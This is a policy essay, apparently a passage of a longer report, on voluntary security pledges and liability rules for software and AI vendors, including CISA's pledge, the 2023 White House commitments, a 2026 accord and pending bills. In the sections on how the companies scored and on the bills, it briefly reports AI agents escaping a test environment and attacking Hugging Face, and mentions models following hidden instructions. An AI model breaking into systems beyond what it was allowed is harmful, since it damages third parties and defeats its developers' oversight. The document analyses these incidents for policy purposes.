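Some of the testimony favoured binding rules. Fry said makers of industrial control systems mostly talked about secure design until the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act took effect, then assigned engineers to comply with it. Richberg thought the Food and Drug Administration, which has binding rules for medical devices, was a couple of years ahead of CISA. Both remarks are impressions, and stricter rules might bring customers to Fry's company, which sells security software. Richberg's remark is harder to discount because he had helped write the voluntary pledge. A fourth witness, Srinivas Mukkamala, a former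 chief product officer at the software company Ivanti, wanted vendors to face some liability for errors.

### Who checks the CISA pledge

CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* says the agency "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". Six months after the launch, 248 companies had signed and about 15 had published concrete reports, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Cable, who helped lead the initiative, was pleased with the reports and said the pledge was helping companies make small improvements faster.

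CISA did not plan to remove companies that failed to report. Cable expected gaps on the agency's website to make those companies obvious. Cable also said CISA would ask a civil-society organisation for an independent review of progress, because the agency did not want to be both convener and judge. No such review seems to have appeared.

In June 2025, a month after the first signers' deadline, the website linked to reports from only ten companies. These included AWS and Microsoft but not Google, even though it had published a white paper. A customer therefore can't tell from the page whether an unlisted company has done nothing or has published its report elsewhere.

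Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the pledge, resigned from CISA in April 2025, when about 300 firms had signed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Companies have kept signing the pledge, and Bright Defense, a security firm, put the total at 367 in June 2026. But CISA's capacity to follow up is doubtful. In October, the agency was still recovering from major staff cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). It has also moved its announcement of the pledge to its archive. DiMolfetta reported that Lord and Zabierek launched their own software safety organisation in November, hoping to take the work further.

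### The White House commitments of 2023

AI developers have made separate promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

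Two of the commitments deal directly with security. The companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models by looking for insider threats and limiting access to people who need it. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties. Another commitment is to test models before release, including for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

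The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. No administration has cancelled them, though the US Chamber of Commerce asked for that in 2025. When FedScoop looked into this shortly before President Trump returned to office, only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they were keeping the commitments.

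### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

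The average score was 53%. The table gives the results for some of the best-known firms, with separate scores for the three indicators on protecting model weights.

| | All 30 indicators | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 17% |

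Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on model weight security, and only Anthropic said it had a programme for insider threats. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July group already did.

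The study measures disclosure, so a zero does not show that a company broke its promise. A company may guard its weights very well and say nothing, because describing its defences could help a thief. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues accept both points and add that the commitment on weights made little sense for signers that mostly do not develop models.

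Secrecy cannot explain all the low scores, though. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weights using public documents, so some disclosure is evidently possible without giving much away. The scores for outside reporting of flaws are stronger evidence. Companies have good reason to advertise a bounty, since it works only if researchers know about it, yet the average score in this category was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

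The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the same company's other conduct conflicted with them. A high score also does not guarantee safe operations. OpenAI ranked first, but in July 2026 it lost control of models that then attacked Hugging Face. A customer who took the ranking as a measure of how carefully each company runs its systems would have been misled, though the study was not designed to predict such an incident.

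It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, match each promise to the companies it suits, and have signers report on their actions after about six months.

### The accord of September 2026

The latest pledge followed a summer in which AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their own models. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments.

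Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Monitor models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, and make sure they do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls.
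4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the reports.

If a company had followed these steps before a test like OpenAI's, its own staff, an outside auditor and board members should all have had a chance to notice a weak test environment. The 2023 commitments provided less, since they included no way to monitor whether companies complied. However, the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

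The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. On the day of the signing, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear. The text leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later. Earlier that month, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

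Two weeks before the signing, 20 organisations urged the Senate to make independent audits compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether AI companies were keeping their own security commitments. The accord's auditors could help answer that question, but they report to the companies' boards, and neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues mention any duty to publish what they find.

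## Would liability hold back innovation? The arguments and the evidence

Liability can hold back new products, and it has done so in medical devices. How much it would hold back AI depends on the liability rule. Most of the industry's objections are stronger against strict liability than against a negligence standard like the one the White House proposed in 2023.

### Fear of lawsuits

Opponents say the fear of lawsuits delays useful products or stops their development. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) made this case against the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. In SC Media's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, worries that people would exploit a new liability regime for money and set companies up to fail. In a summary published by the Senate Judiciary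 Committee, supporters of the AI LEAD Act reply that companies could keep innovating but would have a reason to put safety first.

The better reply is that someone already pays for every breach, and liability moves that cost to the vendor, which can often prevent the breach most cheaply.

In a hypothetical example, a product has a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost its customers $200 million. A security control costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss from $4 million a year to $1 million, so the control is worth buying. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at $20 million, the control saves the vendor only $0.3 million a year, so the vendor skips it.

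Without the cap, the vendor buys the control. The vendor then bears the remaining $1 million of expected loss under strict liability, but customers bear it under negligence or a safe harbour that lists the control. Suppose the product earns the vendor $2.5 million a year before any of these costs.

| $ million a year (invented) | Liability capped at $20m | Negligence or safe harbour | Strict liability |
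|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the control | 0 (skipped) | 2 | 2 |
| Vendor's expected payments to customers | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Vendor's profit | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Customers' expected loss after payments | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |

If the vendor can't raise its price, it drops the product under strict liability and keeps it under negligence. Dropping it is a loss to society only if customers gain over $0.5 million a year more from the product than they pay for it, in which case they should be willing to pay $0.5 million more. Strict liability therefore removes a worthwhile product from the market only when something, such as a free competitor, keeps the vendor from raising its price.

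The example assumes that the vendor could pay $200 million. A start-up with $30 million can't lose more than that, so bankruptcy works like a liability cap. On these figures, a vendor with less than about $133 million to lose would skip the control even under strict liability, unless an insurer or a regulator required it.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have tested the innovation argument on physical products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation, and at the sample average they raised research intensity by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative. A plausible explanation is that firms first respond to liability by designing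 safer products and stop only when the costs become too large.

AI vendors in the United States start near the bottom of that range, so a modest increase in liability might do no harm. But because one flaw can affect every customer at once, a vendor could go from almost no liability to a ruinous amount in a day.

Two later studies of medical products give the industry more support. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) examined a sudden rise in liability risk for American suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected field with the change in similar fields over the same period. Innovation fell sharply in implants, whose makers bought the polymers, but the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly.

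AI has a similar supply chain. A developer may sell one model to deployers in dozens of industries. If hospitals brought in 1% of its revenue but most of its legal risk, it could stop serving them, and they would lose a useful tool. The comparison is weaker on blame, because an AI developer does much to determine whether its model follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, while a polymer supplier does not design the implant.

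Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with new product launches at leading medical device firms. Defendants became less likely to introduce new products, as did other firms selling the same category of device. The decline did not spread to other categories, and Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in patenting. Firms may have postponed products or shifted their efforts while continuing to invent. A count of launches also does not separate valuable devices from dangerous ones that may have been worth discouraging.

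None of these studies covers software. The medical ones involve bodily injury, whereas the economic loss rule keeps most claims over security flaws out of court. Unless Congress overrode that rule, the effect on AI vendors would probably be smaller.

### No agreed standard of care

Vendors also object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable AI security, so they can't know in advance whether they have done enough. The objection is fair, because there are few precedents, but courts don't need an industry to agree on a standard first. DFRLab cites the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, in which a court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them. A court judging an AI agent would have more guidance, since AWS, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum already recommend limits outside the model.

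Harm that reasonable care can't prevent is a more serious problem for a negligence rule. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence suits AI agents if careful use still leaves a risk to third parties. Under negligence, they would bear that risk.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, proposes strict liability for this reason. It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards, and says victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a few developers' labs. This is a good argument when the harm is catastrophic or falls on strangers, but a weaker one when it falls on a large business customer, which can ask for audit rights, buy insurance or choose another vendor.

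### Shared blame

A breach usually has several causes, and vendors don't want to pay for all of them. DFRLab asks whether a vendor should owe as much when a foreign state breaks into its product as when an ordinary criminal does. Negligence law handles this fairly well, since a court would be unlikely to expect a small firm to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Courts can also reduce the damages awarded to a customer that was itself careless.

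Vendors can't always avoid liability by blaming the user. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting its defence that users could check the answers themselves. Although the case did not concern a security flaw, a vendor that expects customers to supervise every action of its AI agent would be making much the same argument.

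Contracts often determine how liability is split between developer and deployer. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use them to push liability onto deployers that have little ability to test or fix the model. One solution is the AI LEAD Act, under which deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could seek dismissal if the developer was solvent and available to be sued, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could affect liability caps.

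### Legal cover

Firms might respond to liability by protecting themselves in court and neglecting security. An AI company needs to document an incident to find its cause, but the same document helps a plaintiff prove fault. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarises research arguing that companies therefore record too little, leaving their engineers and boards without information they need.

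Compulsory reporting would make it harder for developers to keep incidents quiet. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for noncompliance, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Such a mandate would work well alongside liability.

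A badly designed safe harbour would make the problem worse. In the invented example, a safe harbour that did not require the $2 million control would let the vendor skip it and still avoid liability, and customers would bear the full $4 million. DFRLab warns that a simple list of practices may be easy to audit but not enough to make software secure. The RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would shield AI developers from some civil suits if they published their models' design specifications (PYMNTS, 2025). Publishing specifications may help outsiders find flaws, but it doesn't fix them.

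Congress could offer weaker protection. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), S. 5051, a Senate bill on AI agents, would give companies certified by a recognised body a rebuttable presumption of compliance. They would be presumed to have followed the rules unless an opponent proved otherwise.

### Open-source authors and the PHP flaws

One objection to liability is that open-source developers give their code away and usually could not pay damages. Two critical flaws in PHP, a free programming language, tested this objection in October 2026. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, and security researchers had found the flaws with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). PHP's maintainers released fixes on October 21. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass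 exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The case therefore helps establish who would owe damages, but not how much they would owe.

If a company sells online shop software built on PHP, making PHP's maintainers pay for a break-in would be pointless and might drive them away. The company, however, earns money from its product and can send customers the fix. Under negligence, it would probably owe nothing for a break-in on October 20, when few people knew of the flaws, but would probably be liable for one a month later if its customers were still exposed. Strict liability could make it pay for both. The 2023 White House proposal would have held companies, not open-source maintainers, liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

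So the objection is a good reason to exempt volunteers but not the companies that profit from their work. AI may also raise what courts expect of those companies. If researchers can use widely available models to find serious flaws, a court may eventually ask why a large vendor didn't run the same check on the free code it sells. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says AI has already caused an alarming rise in the pace of such discoveries.

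### The bills in Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is close to a negligence law. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, to cover AI agents that break into other people's systems. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The senators would also make users liable for reckless deployment, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported.

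In the Hugging Face incident, which involved about 1,200 agents, OpenAI clearly knew that its models could hack, so a case under the bill would probably depend on whether its test environment was reasonably secure. The bill answers several of the industry's objections because it spares careful developers and gives users some of the responsibility. But it carries criminal as well as civil penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Fear of prison could make a company more cautious than fear of damages, because insurance can't cover a prison term.

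The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in October, would go further by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*), so Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were poor.

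The innovation objection is stronger against strict liability, because even a careful developer could be held liable. But third parties have a better claim to strict liability than customers do, because they did not choose the product, gain nothing from it directly and could not negotiate its terms.

The Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act takes the opposite approach. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced it in September after Chinese hackers broke into nearly all the big American telecoms companies. It would create voluntary best practices and an optional certification, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. EPIC says the bill would also limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them.

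The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) could cover suppliers as well as telecoms carriers. It would give industry members seats on the group that writes the practices and sets criteria for the independent assessors. If EPIC is right about the liability limits, the companies the bill protects would help decide what they must do to qualify for that protection. Earlier in 2026, the Federal Communications Commission rescinded security requirements for the sector, so a victim could not rely on them instead.

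Senate Republicans advanced the telecoms bill in committee on November 18, but Democrats boycotted the session and will take control of the committee in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*. The bill's future is uncertain despite its bipartisan sponsors.

BSA, ITI and the US Chamber of Commerce do not appear to have taken public positions on the Hawley-Murphy bill or the CLAIM Act. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", a phrase that could mean a mandate without liability. At the hearing on AI agents, several Republican senators stressed the need to keep up with China. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses that concern by requiring foreign AI providers to register an agent, which could help Americans sue those providers too.

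### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration opposes most new AI rules but says it supports liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build. This approach is appealing because companies can choose their own precautions and pay only when something goes wrong.

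Bessent and Sacks also accuse AI companies of seeking special treatment. Bessent said the labs had asked for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wished, and to stop asking for either a suspension of antitrust law or an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

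The requested antitrust exemption would let rivals agree to slow down without breaking competition law, but would not change what they owe victims. The requested approval process would protect the labs from liability only if approval blocked lawsuits. Bessent and Sacks were criticising the labs, so their descriptions of the requests are weak evidence that the labs wanted immunity.

Legal experts doubt that existing law can do what the administration expects. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

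Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic at the Senate hearing, saying that state tort law and the FTC's powers against unfair practices could be a basis for holding AI companies accountable. Even so, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law over cyberattacks by AI agents. He also recommended strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries.

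The administration's record is mixed. Its AI task force warned in October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. In March, the White House advised states not to hold developers responsible for other people's unlawful use of their models. If states followed that advice and Congress passed no new law, many victims of AI security failures would still have nobody they could sue successfully.

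### Liability and mandates in Europe

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply strict liability to standalone software, including AI systems. Makers can't disclaim this liability by contract. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it.

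The directive is narrower than "strict liability for software" suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used for professional purposes. Neither a hospital whose accounts department shut down for a week nor the business customers in the invented example could use it to recover their losses. Much of the worry about ruinous claims after a breach therefore does not apply to the directive.

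The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does more for those business customers, but it works through mandatory requirements. Makers of digital products must ship them without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings and provide security updates. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they do not compensate the customer.

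Europe may eventually provide evidence of how liability affects software innovation, which the medical studies can't. The directive covers only products placed on the market from December 9, so the first cases are probably years away, as is any effect on what companies launch there.
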